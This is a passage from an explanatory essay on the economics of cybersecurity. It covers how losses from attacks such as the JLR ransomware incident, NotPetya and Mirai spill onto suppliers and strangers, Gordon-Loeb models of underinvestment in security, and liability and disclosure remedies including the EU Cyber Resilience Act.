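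This time suppliers suffered more than customers. A driver can wait a few weeks for a new car, but a company that makes sunroofs for JLR can't easily sell them to anyone else. Many of JLR's suppliers are also small, while the NotPetya study covered mostly large listed firms. In *Pirates without Borders*, a commentary on that study, Gofman (2020) points out that a cyberattack can also spread through credit, when the company under attack pays its suppliers late or asks them for more time. More than three weeks after production stopped, JLR was still working to clear a backlog of payments to suppliers, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). The external loss averages less than £200,000 for each of 5,000 businesses, but a loss of that size may threaten a small supplier with no money coming in more than a £1 billion loss threatens JLR.

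On September 28, the government guaranteed a commercial bank loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The guarantee was meant to support a supply chain that employed about 120,000 people, according to the UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. JLR would repay the loan over five years. *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover* (Mahajan, 2025) reported that the state's export credit agency needed a minister's formal instruction to provide the guarantee because the deal fell outside its normal criteria.

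A loan guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to repay, so adding £1.5 billion to the cost of the attack would overstate it. Guarantees of this type usually cover no more than 80% of the risk. If there was a 2% chance that JLR would default and the bank would recover nothing, the expected cost to taxpayers would be £24 million, less whatever fee the agency charged. Auto Express reports that JLR instead began paying suppliers in advance in early October, with help from a bank.

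A rescue could do more harm by leading other manufacturers to expect state help after an attack, which would give them less reason to pay for security beforehand. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, doubted that this would happen often. He argued in *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (RUSI, 2025) that JLR was unusual because its suppliers employed so many voters in so many parliamentary constituencies.

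### When customers and suppliers can protect themselves

Customers and suppliers, unlike strangers, already deal with the company whose security they depend on, so they can bargain with it as Coase described. A manufacturer can ask its shipping company to meet a security standard or to pay compensation for each day it can't deliver, and can switch shippers if the company refuses. If the shipper's prices and contracts reflect its customers' risk, even a large loss is not an externality.

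Customers can also protect themselves without needing anyone else's agreement. In the NotPetya study, customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the supplier that was hit had no measurable loss, while for those with one to four, profits fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of assets. After the attack, affected customers took on 13 to 15% more new suppliers than similar firms did, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that was hit. The prospect of losing customers gives a company a selfish reason to avoid the next attack.

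But spare suppliers cost money, and a contract protects a customer only to the extent that the customer understands what it is buying. Few manufacturers can judge how well a shipping company protects its servers, so they face the same problem as used-car buyers. A small parts maker that depends on one carmaker for most of its sales also lacks the bargaining power to demand compensation. And a patient in an ambulance has no contract with either hospital about computer security.

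### Ransoms that pay for the next attack

The third way ransomware harms outsiders is through the victim's decision to pay. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) carried an account of a clinic whose attackers wanted $1.5 million. The clinic bargained them down to $435,000 over a weekend and was running again by the end of Monday. Paying made sense for the clinic if closing for weeks would have cost it more than that.

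Ransom payments go to people who make their living by attacking others. Hive, the gang that hit Johnson Memorial, targeted more than 1,500 hospitals, school districts and financial firms in over 80 countries. McGlave and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one group writes the ransomware and others pay to use it, so one clinic's ransom can help improve a program that many criminals use. If no victim ever paid, the gangs would have to give up ransomware. But a single clinic can't bring that about by refusing to pay, and it would bear all the losses from its refusal.

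The size of this externality depends on how many further attacks a ransom makes possible. If a $435,000 ransom financed one more equally harmful attack, the ratio would be about one, and if it financed ten, the ratio would be about ten. Much of the money may go to the criminals' living expenses, in which case it mainly encourages them to continue. Counting a gang's later victims doesn't show how many attacks the ransom caused, because some of them would have happened anyway.

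Paying a ransom can also help outsiders. The clinic's patients got care again sooner because the clinic paid. A ban on ransom payments would protect future victims, but it would also harm people like these patients by delaying their care.

### Cheaper attacks

During 2026, AI made it cheaper to find and exploit flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers run software that security testers wrote to look for weaknesses automatically on cheap open AI models, or on commercial models reached through illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

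The agency found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. But an AI tool can now find in minutes a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Cheaper attacks can raise the cost that insecure software imposes on others, even when they lead the maker to fix it. The camera maker described earlier has a password flaw that causes $10 million of expected losses, $1 million of them its own, and it could halve the losses for $2 million. If cheaper attacks double the losses, strangers can expect to lose $18 million instead of $9 million. The fix would then save the maker only $1 million, so it still wouldn't be worthwhile. The maker would save more than the fix costs only if the losses more than quadrupled. The fix would then cut strangers' expected losses from about $36 million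 to about $18 million, which is still twice the original amount.

Cheaper attacks make a given flaw more costly to outsiders, but they also give its owner more reason to fix it. Outsiders lose more money even if the ratio of external to private cost stays the same, and that ratio might change too. Criminals who do the work by hand tend to choose victims who can afford a large ransom, while those with a cheap tool can also attack small firms, some of which supply much larger ones.

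The evidence from autumn 2026 is about attacks rather than losses. The NCSC did not quantify the rise or estimate who paid for it. Three weeks earlier, officials had warned of a coming surge but said that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase with the number of known flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The agency's annual report forecasts that AI is highly likely to make ransomware and other attacks more efficient, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*.

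Defenders have the same AI technology. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn. But a patch protects only those who install it, as NotPetya's victims found. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for British organizations' exposure to weaknesses they had lived with for years.

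## Why does private security spending fall short, and by how much?

The ratio of external to private loss shows how much of the damage an organization ignores, but how much more it should spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. If $10,000 would halve a hospital's risk of ransomware, a hospital that ignored its patients' losses might make a serious mistake by not spending it. If no further precaution would help, ignoring those losses would make no difference to its spending.

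Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built what became the standard model for this calculation.

### What a firm spends to protect itself

The firm in the model has information to protect, such as a customer list. Suppose a breach would cost it $400,000, an attack is certain, and the attack has a 64% chance of success if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm's expected loss is then $256,000.

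How much it should spend depends on the breach function, which is the relation between money spent on security and the remaining probability of a successful attack. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the probability, that each dollar achieves less than the one before, and that no sum makes the firm perfectly safe. One of their simplest breach functions is:

remaining probability = v ÷ (1 + αz)

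Here v is the initial probability, z is the amount spent, and α measures how well security spending works. If α is 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the probability. The next halving costs $200,000, and the one after that $400,000.

A firm that cares only about its own losses spends until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of its own expected loss. An extra dollar lowers the probability by vα ÷ (1 + αz)². Multiplying this by the loss, L, gives the saving, so the firm stops when:

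vαL ÷ (1 + αz)² = 1

In the example, vαL is 0.64 × 0.00001 × 400,000 = 2.56, so the first dollar saves $2.56. The saving from each additional dollar falls to $1 when 1 + αz reaches 1.6, the square root of 2.56, at z = $60,000. The probability of a breach is then 0.64 ÷ 1.6, or 40%. Spending $60,000 cuts the firm's expected loss by $96,000, but another $60,000 would cut it by only about $44,000.

If vαL is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. With these numbers, a firm that stood to lose less than $156,250 would spend nothing on security, however much other people stood to lose. Many makers of cheap cameras may be in this position.

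### Adding other people's losses

In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. To find the socially optimal spending, they counted everyone's losses instead of only the firm's. If outsiders would also lose $400,000, the total loss is $800,000 and vαL doubles to 5.12. The optimal spending is $126,274, which lowers the probability of a breach to 28%. The firm still spends $60,000, because its own loss hasn't changed.

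For two broad families of breach function, Gordon and Loeb proved in their original model that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing. When outsiders' losses are included, the ceiling becomes the same fraction of everyone's expected loss. In the example, that loss is 64% of $800,000, or $512,000, so the ceiling is about $188,000.

This result depends on the assumption that firms can buy security in small amounts, without a large fixed cost before it starts to work. Suppose the only useful precaution were a $200,000 system that stopped every attack. A firm with an expected loss of $256,000 should buy it, even though it costs 78% of that loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that fixed costs would raise the percentage. They also left open whether the ceiling holds for every smooth breach function that meets their basic assumptions.

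### When outsiders lose much more than the firm

A firm stops spending on security when one more dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only one dollar. If a breach costs everyone, including the firm, 100 times what it costs the firm alone, that dollar would reduce the total expected loss by $100. This holds whenever the probability of a breach falls smoothly as spending rises, but how much more society should spend depends on how quickly the savings from each further dollar shrink.

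In the other family of breach functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the remaining probability is v raised to the power of 1 + αz. With the same numbers as before, every additional $155,000 halves the probability, no matter how much the firm has already spent. The table compares this constant cost with the earlier function, in which each halving costs twice as much as the last. The rows for 100 and 10,000 extend the model well beyond the examples in the two papers.

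| Total loss as a multiple of the firm's own | Optimum if each halving costs more | Breach probability | Optimum if each halving costs the same | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the firm's own choice) | $60,000 | 40% | $30,000 | 56% |
| 2 | $126,274 | 28% | $185,000 | 28% |
| 100 | $1.5 million | 4% | $1.06 million | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | $15.9 million | 0.4% | $2.09 million | 0.006% |

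If each halving of the expected loss costs more than the last, and the total loss is 100 times the firm's own, the firm spends $60,000 when it should spend $1.5 million. The extra $1.44 million would cut the total expected loss from $16 million to $1.6 million. If the total loss is 10,000 times the firm's own, the firm should spend 265 times what it does.

If each halving costs the same, that last figure is only 70. When the loss is a hundred times larger, it is worth making a breach a hundred times less likely, which takes between six and seven more halvings and costs about $1 million in total.

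There may also be no shortfall. Suppose the only known precaution costs $60,000 and lowers the probability of a breach from 64% to 40%, and the firm buys it to protect itself. Even if outsiders stood to lose 10,000 times as much as the firm, the socially optimal spending would still be $60,000. Dourado's heavily guarded bank is in much the same position.

For products that are very easy to break into, the shortfall can be much larger. Suppose that an attack has a 90% chance of success instead of 64%. In the second family of breach functions, each halving of that chance then costs about $658,000. The first dollar of security spending saves the firm only 38 cents, so it spends nothing. But if the total loss is 100 times the firm's own, optimal spending is about $3.5 million, which would lower the chance of success to about 2%. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm may do best to protect information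 of middling vulnerability and leave its most vulnerable information alone, but this may be very bad for everyone else.

These figures are only illustrations, because Gordon and Loeb chose their breach functions for simplicity and did not fit them to data. They also excluded catastrophic losses, because their model assumes that a firm cares only about the average outcome, and a firm that could lose everything would pay extra to avoid the risk. This exclusion may not matter much for the largest loss in the table, $4 billion, which a whole economy can absorb. It is harder to believe that a formula for a firm that spends $60,000 would still hold for spending of $16 million.

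Measured ratios for software are also much lower than 100. A rough estimate for NotPetya is that outsiders lost four times as much as the direct victims. At that ratio, the total loss would be five times the firm's own, and optimal spending would be about $258,000, a little over four times what the firm spends. The larger multiples matter mainly for AI, which could do far more damage than ransomware has.

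### Security that depends on other people's precautions

The firm in this model controls its own security, but a firm on a network is also exposed to its neighbors' carelessness. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airlines that transfer bags to one another. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline.

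In their example of two airlines, an airline that doesn't screen its passengers' bags has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb in one of them. If the other airline doesn't screen either, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag. Screening costs $95, but it covers only the bags that an airline checks in itself.

If the other airline screens, screening saves $100, which is more than its $95 cost. If the other airline doesn't screen, a transferred bomb will destroy the plane a fifth of the time anyway, so screening saves only $80 and isn't worthwhile. As a result, either both airlines screen, at a cost of $95 each, or neither does, and each has an expected loss of $280.

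This problem may be easier to solve than an ordinary externality. Each airline will screen out of self-interest if it trusts the other to screen, so an industry agreement might work without a tax or a fine. But this is true only if screening costs less than $100. At $150, both airlines would still be better off if both screened, but each would save money by secretly stopping.

The example also depends on how much risk the other airline poses. In one passage, Kunreuther and Heal define the 20% as the chance that a dangerous bag, once on one airline, will move to the other. Under that definition, the risk from the other airline would be only 2%. Screening would then save an airline $98 even if the other did nothing, so both would screen.

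Computer networks may be worse than airlines in this respect, because an infected machine can attack many others, while a bag goes to only one airline at a time. In the later journal version, *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that the incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. For example, if ten unprotected neighbors each had an independent 20% chance of infecting a machine, a precaution that would save its owner $100 without those neighbors would save only about $11. NotPetya spread somewhat like this, using stolen passwords to enter computers whose owners had installed the patch.

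Firms that share a network may also rely on one another's security spending, a problem Varian analyzed in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Suppose that two firms share a network, that a breach would cost each of them $400,000, and that its probability depends on their combined spending, according to the first breach function above. Once they have spent $60,000 between them, neither firm gains by spending more, although the optimum for the two together is $126,274. One firm may pay the whole $60,000 while the other pays nothing. If ten such firms shared the network, the optimum would be about $406,000, but they would still spend only $60,000 in total.

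Sometimes security depends instead on the least careful firm, because an attacker who gets into one firm can get into all of them. Each of the two firms will then match the other's spending up to $60,000. Spending $60,000 each is also the best outcome for the two together, because the network now becomes safer only if both spend more. But each firm will also match any lower amount, including zero, so a firm that expects the other to spend little has no reason to spend more.

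### Buyers who can't judge security, and sellers in a hurry

If customers could recognize insecure products, the maker would lose sales after a breach. In the model, $400,000 of lost sales would raise the firm's security spending as much as making it pay for $400,000 of outsiders' losses. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) reports a common view that this market pressure is too weak.

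The used-car model partly explains the shortfall, though it needs some changes to fit software. Hahn and Layne-Farrar (2006), in *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, point out that every copy of a program is the same, unlike two used cars of the same model. Buyers instead struggle to tell whether one word processor is safer than another. A large company can pay a specialist to find out, but a household or a small business usually can't.

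Buyers may not learn much from experience either. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* considers users for whom it takes too much effort to tell a security failure from an ordinary malfunction. When their computer crashes, they don't know whether an attacker or a bug caused it, so a maker that spends more on preventing attacks gets little credit for it.

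Even well-informed buyers may prefer speed and features to security. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for measuring the security of computer systems, which federal agencies were supposed to use when choosing what to buy. Companies built systems that met the criteria, but the agencies refused to buy them because the systems were slower and had fewer features than ordinary products. Extra features help sell software but also make it more complex and harder to secure.

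Security work also delays releases, and Anderson observed that vendors gain by shipping early. In 2002, Microsoft stopped adding features to Windows for two months so that about 8,500 people could work on security. Hahn and Layne-Farrar cite an estimate that this cost at least $200 million in lost productivity. Microsoft could accept the delay because Windows already dominated its market, but a new company that paused for two months might lose its customers to a rival.

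Competition can make a firm spend too little on security even if a breach would harm nobody else. Suppose that every dollar the firm in the worked example spends on security also delays its product enough to lose a dollar of profit to a rival. Each dollar of security work then costs the firm two dollars, so it stops at about $13,000 of work instead of $60,000. But the lost profit isn't a loss to society if the rival's product is just as good, because the rival gains what the firm loses. The delay does cause some loss to society, though, because customers wait longer for a useful product.

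### Deploying too much

A firm can also reduce the risk to outsiders by using or selling less of a risky product. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Wider use makes the firm more productive, up to a point, but gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful attack more damaging. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI broader access to their data and other systems, and cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

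The table shows the results for four industries. Deployment is an index with no natural unit, and every firm would choose 4 if there were no risk of attack. The column in which society sets both deployment and security comes from putting Choi's example values into the model's formula.

| Industry | Outsiders' loss for each $1 the firm loses | Firm's choice of deployment | Optimum if society sets deployment and security | Optimum if society sets only deployment |
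|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Health care | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The firms limit deployment considerably to protect themselves, but not enough to protect everyone else. The optimal level of deployment is lowest when a regulator can restrict deployment but can't make the firm spend more on security, because less deployment is then the only way to reduce the risk.

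The financial firm also shows why a company's total security spending can be misleading, since it spends more than is socially optimal overall but protects each use of AI too little. Left to itself, it spends 1.07 on security, or about 0.58 per unit of deployment. At the social optimum, it would spend about 1.24 per unit but deploy much less AI, so its total would be only 0.65.

Choi based the relative size of the firms' own losses on average breach costs but picked the outsiders' losses for illustration, so the numbers are not estimates of how much AI a bank or hospital should use. The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders, which could be large in health care, where AI might help hospitals treat patients better. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. People would probably also buy fewer insecure cameras if the price included the damage from botnets.

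### Do markets already provide enough security?

Hahn and Layne-Farrar accept that these market failures exist but doubt that they matter much to everyone. They argue that an internet user with a firewall, up-to-date antivirus software and good habits will probably stay safe even if another user downloads files carelessly and picks up viruses.

Hahn and Layne-Farrar also argue that leaving known flaws unpatched can be sensible. If 5% of the 5,500 flaws recorded in 2002 affected a large company, and each took 15 minutes to read about and an hour to patch, one administrator would need about 43 working days to deal with them all. The company might reasonably fix only the serious ones. Firms do invest in security. The worldwide security market was worth $27 billion in 2004, and 97% of the organizations in a 2005 survey used firewalls.

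Careful users are less able to protect themselves against botnets. Hahn and Layne-Farrar concede that if an attacker uses a careless user's computer to take down a website, careful users may lose access to the site and its owner may lose money. For example, a home firewall would not have helped anyone reach PayPal during the attack on Dyn.

The patching example compares the 43 days only with the company's own losses. On that basis, a company may be right to ignore a flaw. But *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* notes that many users don't patch when patching is costly, and that this raises the risk for all users. If an unpatched machine would help spread a worm, the same 43 days might be well worth it to society.

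A firm can spend heavily on security and still spend too little. The firm in the worked example spends $60,000, nearly a quarter of its expected loss, even when the social optimum is 25 times as high. Dourado cites an estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that firms overinvest in security, because it earns them a lower return than their other technology does. But the same spending could still have a high return for outsiders.

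Dourado replies differently about botnets, arguing that their targets may be able to avoid the harm most cheaply. In 2008 a Georgian newspaper under attack from Russia moved to Blogger, which runs on Google's large network. Dourado argues that this costs much less than training users not to get infected. That is probably true, but with the Mirai botnet the alternative was for camera makers to stop using the same few passwords, which would have been much easier than training camera owners.

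Internet providers also put pressure on one another. Their security staff know each other and act on complaints about attacks from their networks, partly because they will need the same favor later. Dourado thinks making providers legally liable could damage this cooperation. The cooperation may help explain why some providers cleaned up after Mirai, but a camera maker has no such relationship with the people its products harm. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, has argued that users bear the costs of intrusions because no mechanism makes software manufacturers pay when their products fail to stop them.

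The hardest challenge Dourado poses is to name worthwhile precautions that firms neglect. If nobody knows what else would work, better incentives won't help much. But the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University found in the early 2000s that most intrusions exploited known weaknesses with existing remedies, and Britain's NCSC found much the same in 2026. Some of those remedies may have cost more than they were worth, but giving each camera a different factory password would have cost very little and would have kept Mirai out of most of the devices it infected.

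## Have laws and liability made software makers bear more of the cost?

A law can change what a software maker does without making it pay for all the harm. The camera maker described earlier could halve $10 million of expected losses by spending $2 million on a fix, but it bore only $1 million of those losses. If courts also made it pay a little over a third of the strangers' $9 million, the fix would save it more than $2 million, so it would buy it. In practice, software makers have paid strangers almost nothing.

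### Why software makers rarely pay

Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity* points out that software companies have long avoided liability for flaws in their products. They limit their liability to their own customers through the license, which typically says that the customer accepts the program as it is and that the maker owes at most the purchase price. In 2000, the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld such a term against M. A. Mortenson, a building contractor whose software had produced a bid $1.95 million too low. The maker already knew about the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers.

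A shop owner whose website goes offline never agreed to the camera's license. But American courts usually refuse to make a careless company compensate strangers for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage. In 2009, for example, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected negligence claims by credit unions that had paid for fraud and new cards after thieves stole card numbers from BJ's Wholesale Club.

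Judges worry that without the rule, one mistake could expose a company to claims from everyone whose business it disrupted. An economic argument for the rule is that one firm's lost sales are often a rival's gain. That argument doesn't apply when a credit union has to replace thousands of cards, because nobody gains from the replacement.

The maker can also blame the criminal, and a court may agree that the deliberate crime, rather than the flaw that made it possible, is the legal cause of the harm. But in 1970 a federal appeals court held a landlord in Washington, D.C., responsible for an intruder's attack on a tenant, because the landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building and had let its security decline. A camera maker could similarly foresee that attackers would try its factory password, but it doesn't have the kind of relationship with the shop owner that a landlord has with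 a tenant.

According to Moore, the legal scholars Lichtman and Posner argue for sometimes holding a third party liable for harm a wrongdoer causes. The argument is strongest when the wrongdoer is beyond the reach of the law or can't pay, and the third party is well placed to prevent the harm. Lichtman and Posner were writing about internet providers, but their argument fits camera makers at least as well.

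In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) used legal cases to estimate the external losses and how much of them the legal system had made companies bear. They aimed only for approximate magnitudes, and the 2013 theft of 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target shows why greater precision is difficult. Target paid $10 million to settle with customers, or 25 cents per card number, but many customers had lost little because banks refund most card fraud. Trade groups for banks and credit unions put their members' costs, mainly for replacing cards, at more than $200 million. Target agreed to pay up to about $106 million, roughly half that amount, to settle with Visa, Mastercard and the banks.

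Half would be more than enough to persuade the imaginary camera maker. But Target paid as the company that had failed to protect the data, and the makers of its software weren't part of these settlements. The banks were also linked to Target through the card networks, as a stranger wouldn't be.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The mistake, which involved no criminal attack, crashed about 8.5 million computers and stopped work at thousands of companies, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand.

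Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike reported about $34 million in costs from the outage in the following quarter, less than 1% of that. The $34 million doesn't include all of the discounts and extra products it gave customers.

Shareholders fared worse at first. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in less than two weeks, which took more than $20 billion off the company's value. A fall that large gives managers a strong reason to test updates more carefully, whatever the courts decide. But investors mostly feared that customers would leave. Few did, and the share price recovered within a year.

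Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited any liability to single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its claims, including one for gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness that such limits don't always cover.

Delta chose CrowdStrike and could have asked for better terms, so its loss is not a typical externality, whereas its stranded passengers had no say in the choice. A federal judge in Texas dismissed passengers' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, ruling that the law deregulating American airlines overrode their claims. Because that reason is specific to air travel, the case is weak evidence of what other people who have no contract with a software maker could recover.

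### Rules for new devices

Governments and internet providers have tried several ways to reduce the harm from insecure software. The table shows how much is known about each.

| Remedy | When | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| American state laws that make companies disclose data breaches | From 2003 | A small fall in identity theft |
| Quarantine of infected customers by an internet provider | Trial in 2017 and 2018 | More infections removed, and faster |
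| British ban on default passwords | From April 29, 2024 | Not yet known |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 11, 2026; main duties from December 11, 2027 | Too new |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Too new |
| American proposal to shift liability to software makers | March 2023 | Never became law |

The British ban addresses the flaw that Mirai exploited. Companies that sell internet-connected devices to consumers must give each unit its own password or have the buyer set one. They must also publish a way to report flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a short one is legal if the maker states it. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

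A fine can make a company bear an external cost even though the victims receive none of the money. In the camera example, the $2 million fix saves the maker only $500,000 of its own losses. A $10 million fine for leaving the flaw in place would make up the $1.5 million difference if the maker thought it had at least a 15% chance of paying it. The chance may be much lower for a small foreign brand that sells through an online marketplace.

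It will be hard to tell whether the ban has reduced attacks. Old cameras are still in use, most infected devices are outside Britain, and newer botnets such as Aisuru rely more on software flaws than on factory passwords. But a maker that changes its passwords for British buyers may find it cheaper to ship the same version everywhere, which would also protect websites in countries without such a law.

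The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering hardware and software from baby monitors to computer programs. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) adds that a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The same first two deadlines apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month. Eight days before these requirements took effect, Brombach (2026) noted in *CRA Reporting* that the reporting platform wasn't available yet.

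The main duties will probably change makers' spending more. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to check the components they buy, which could put pressure on chip suppliers that still include the abandoned Boa server in their software kits. The maximum fine will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

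The European Commission's summary of the Act, quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026), presents it mainly as protection for buyers. But the Act also requires products to minimize their effect on services that other devices and networks provide. This is a duty to third parties, and a camera that anyone could use to flood a website with traffic would presumably breach it.

Some software makers think the Act demands too much. Tsai quotes a developer who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy" and complains that the five years restart whenever someone buys a particular version of an app. In November 2026, a German press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), called for slimming the law to ease the burden on medium-sized companies. Five years of updates for a program with few users could well cost more than the harm they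 prevent, and a small company might withdraw the program instead. But half a million machines still run Boa in large part because makers stop issuing updates.

Apart from its reporting rules, the Act generally won't apply to individual products already on the market in December 2027, so a camera bought this year could stay vulnerable well into the 2030s.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law by December 9, 2026, also extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Under strict liability, injured people must still show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove negligence.

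Under the directive, a maker can't exclude its liability through a license, or reduce it because a criminal exploited the flaw. It can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. But people can claim only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and companies can't claim at all. The shop owner whose website went offline would get nothing, and neither would the companies that lost money because NotPetya shut down their shipping firm.

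The directive might do more for hospital patients. If ransomware shut down a European hospital and a patient died, the family could in principle sue the maker of the software that let the attackers in. They would have to identify the flaw and show that the attack caused the death, though a court can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too difficult for them to obtain. The court would have to decide whether the patient would have lived without the attack, which the study of American hospitals couldn't establish for individual patients.

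Moore gives several reasons to be wary of software liability. If every new line of code creates a risk of being sued, companies will write less code. Graduate students might stop contributing to free programs such as Linux for fear of a lawsuit years later. And since even careful testing misses some bugs, liability won't produce flawless software. The directive addresses the concern about free programs by exempting free and open-source software that people develop outside a business. Its test for a defect is whether a product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, so a bug alone doesn't make a program defective. The directive may still slow innovation, but it will take years for the first cases to show how much.

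The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that might have shifted more of the cost to software makers. It would have stopped makers with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. It would also have protected companies from lawsuits if they followed secure development practices. No such law had passed when the administration left office in January 2025. In June 2025, President Trump canceled a plan to make federal contractors submit proof that they developed their software securely.

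### Making companies disclose breaches

A cheaper remedy is to require companies to disclose data breaches. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and Moore counted 44 states with similar laws by 2010. States adopted these laws at different times, so the economists Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare identity theft reports before and after each law. In the final version of their study, they found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

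Several things may have contributed to this. Moore reports that companies spent more on precautions such as encrypting hard drives, and that firms' share prices fell after they announced breaches. People who were warned could also watch their accounts, although Lam reports that more than 90% of the victims of a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint didn't take up the free help it offered.

Disclosure works less well when the victims are strangers, because buyers have little selfish reason to protect them. Moore warns that better information won't necessarily correct an externality. But disclosure can sometimes help. Since 1986, American manufacturers have had to disclose which toxic chemicals they release, and this has reduced pollution even though much of the harm falls on neighbors who don't buy the products. However, people can find out which factory is polluting their town, while the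 shop owner can't easily learn which brands of camera were used in the attack.

### Cleaning up devices already in use

Internet providers can reach the cameras that laws on new products don't cover. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai between 2016 and 2018 belonged to home broadband networks. The researchers worked with a European provider with several million customers to test whether it could get infected customers to remove the malware.

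They randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. The provider put one group in quarantine, which blocked everything except 41 approved sites, such as webmail, online banking and sources of antivirus software. Trying to open any other site brought up a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The quarantined customers got the same advice by email. A second group got only the email, and a control group heard nothing for 14 days.

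| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine helped, but less than the 92% might suggest. Of the 40 quarantined customers, 37 were clean after two weeks, but about 30 probably would have been clean without it. The email had no measurable effect, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

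Many devices recovered without help partly because a restart removes Mirai, but Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why the devices stayed clean. In their laboratory, Mirai took less than two minutes on average to reinfect a home router after a restart. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase of the study, only five had another infection in the next five months. Many customers had disconnected a device or changed a password, but this can't explain why most infections in the control group also did not return.

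Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got only an email. In the earlier phase, 18 of the 97 customers complained that they couldn't work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the calls and may lose customers, while most of the benefit goes to websites it has no dealings with. The provider didn't quarantine business customers or those of its cheaper brand. It also relied on a nonprofit's list of infections, which on a typical day included about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could detect.

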